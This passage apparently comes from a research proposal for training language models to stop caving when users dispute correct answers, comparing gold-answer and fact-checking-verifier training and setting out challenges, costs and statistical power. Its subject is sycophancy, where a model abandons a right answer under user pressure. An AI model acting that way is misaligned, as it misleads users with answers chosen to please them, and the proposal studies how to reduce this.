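Comparing the first two copies would measure how much performance is lost by using the verifier, and the third copy, with random errors, would help explain the loss. If the verifier's copy did about as well as the third, the verifier's error rates would be a good guide to the size of the loss. If it did worse, the cause would probably be systematic errors, such as rejecting every poorly documented claim.

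The questions should include well-documented facts, obscure ones and ones on which sources disagree. As in *OpenFC*, the search should block pages that would leak the answers, in this case quiz sites and copies of the question sets. The researchers would sample first answers from the starting model and keep equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They would challenge each answer without evidence, with accurate evidence and with false evidence. Ma and colleagues used only accurate evidence, so their models could not learn that a quoted source may be wrong. The same evidence should appear both as a quotation and as the user's own view.

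The verifier would judge the final answer in each reply without information about which answer the user preferred. Replies with the same answer would share a verdict, so labelling 4,000 disputes with three different final answers each would cost about $13,900 at DeepFact-Eval's price of $1.16 per claim. VeriScore would be far cheaper and could serve as a second version of copy 2.

After training, the researchers would challenge every copy of the model on new questions and grade the replies against the gold answers. Suppose that a challenge lowers the untrained model's accuracy by 5 points but raises the gold-trained copy's by 10 and the verifier-trained copy's by 7. Training with gold answers would then have improved the effect of a challenge by 15 points and training with the verifier by 12, or 80% as much. The researchers would also need to report caving, correcting and abstention separately.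 In *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, Ranaldi and Pucci (2026) trained a model that can also ask for clarification, which may be the best reply when a user disputes the premiere date of a work that premiered in two versions. Graders should count clarifying questions separately from evasions.

The tests would need to be large. Even with 1,000 right first answers per copy, the difference between caving on 10% and on 13% would barely be statistically significant. Results also vary between training runs. In the experiment by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the resist-only 70B model kept a share of its right answers that had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across three runs. Each copy would therefore need several training runs, as well as tests with new wording and repeated objections.

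Even a good result would apply only to questions with gold answers, where a trainer doesn't need a verifier. The researchers could then train another copy on disputed claims from long answers. They could also have people research a random sample of the test disputes without seeing the verifier's verdicts or search results.
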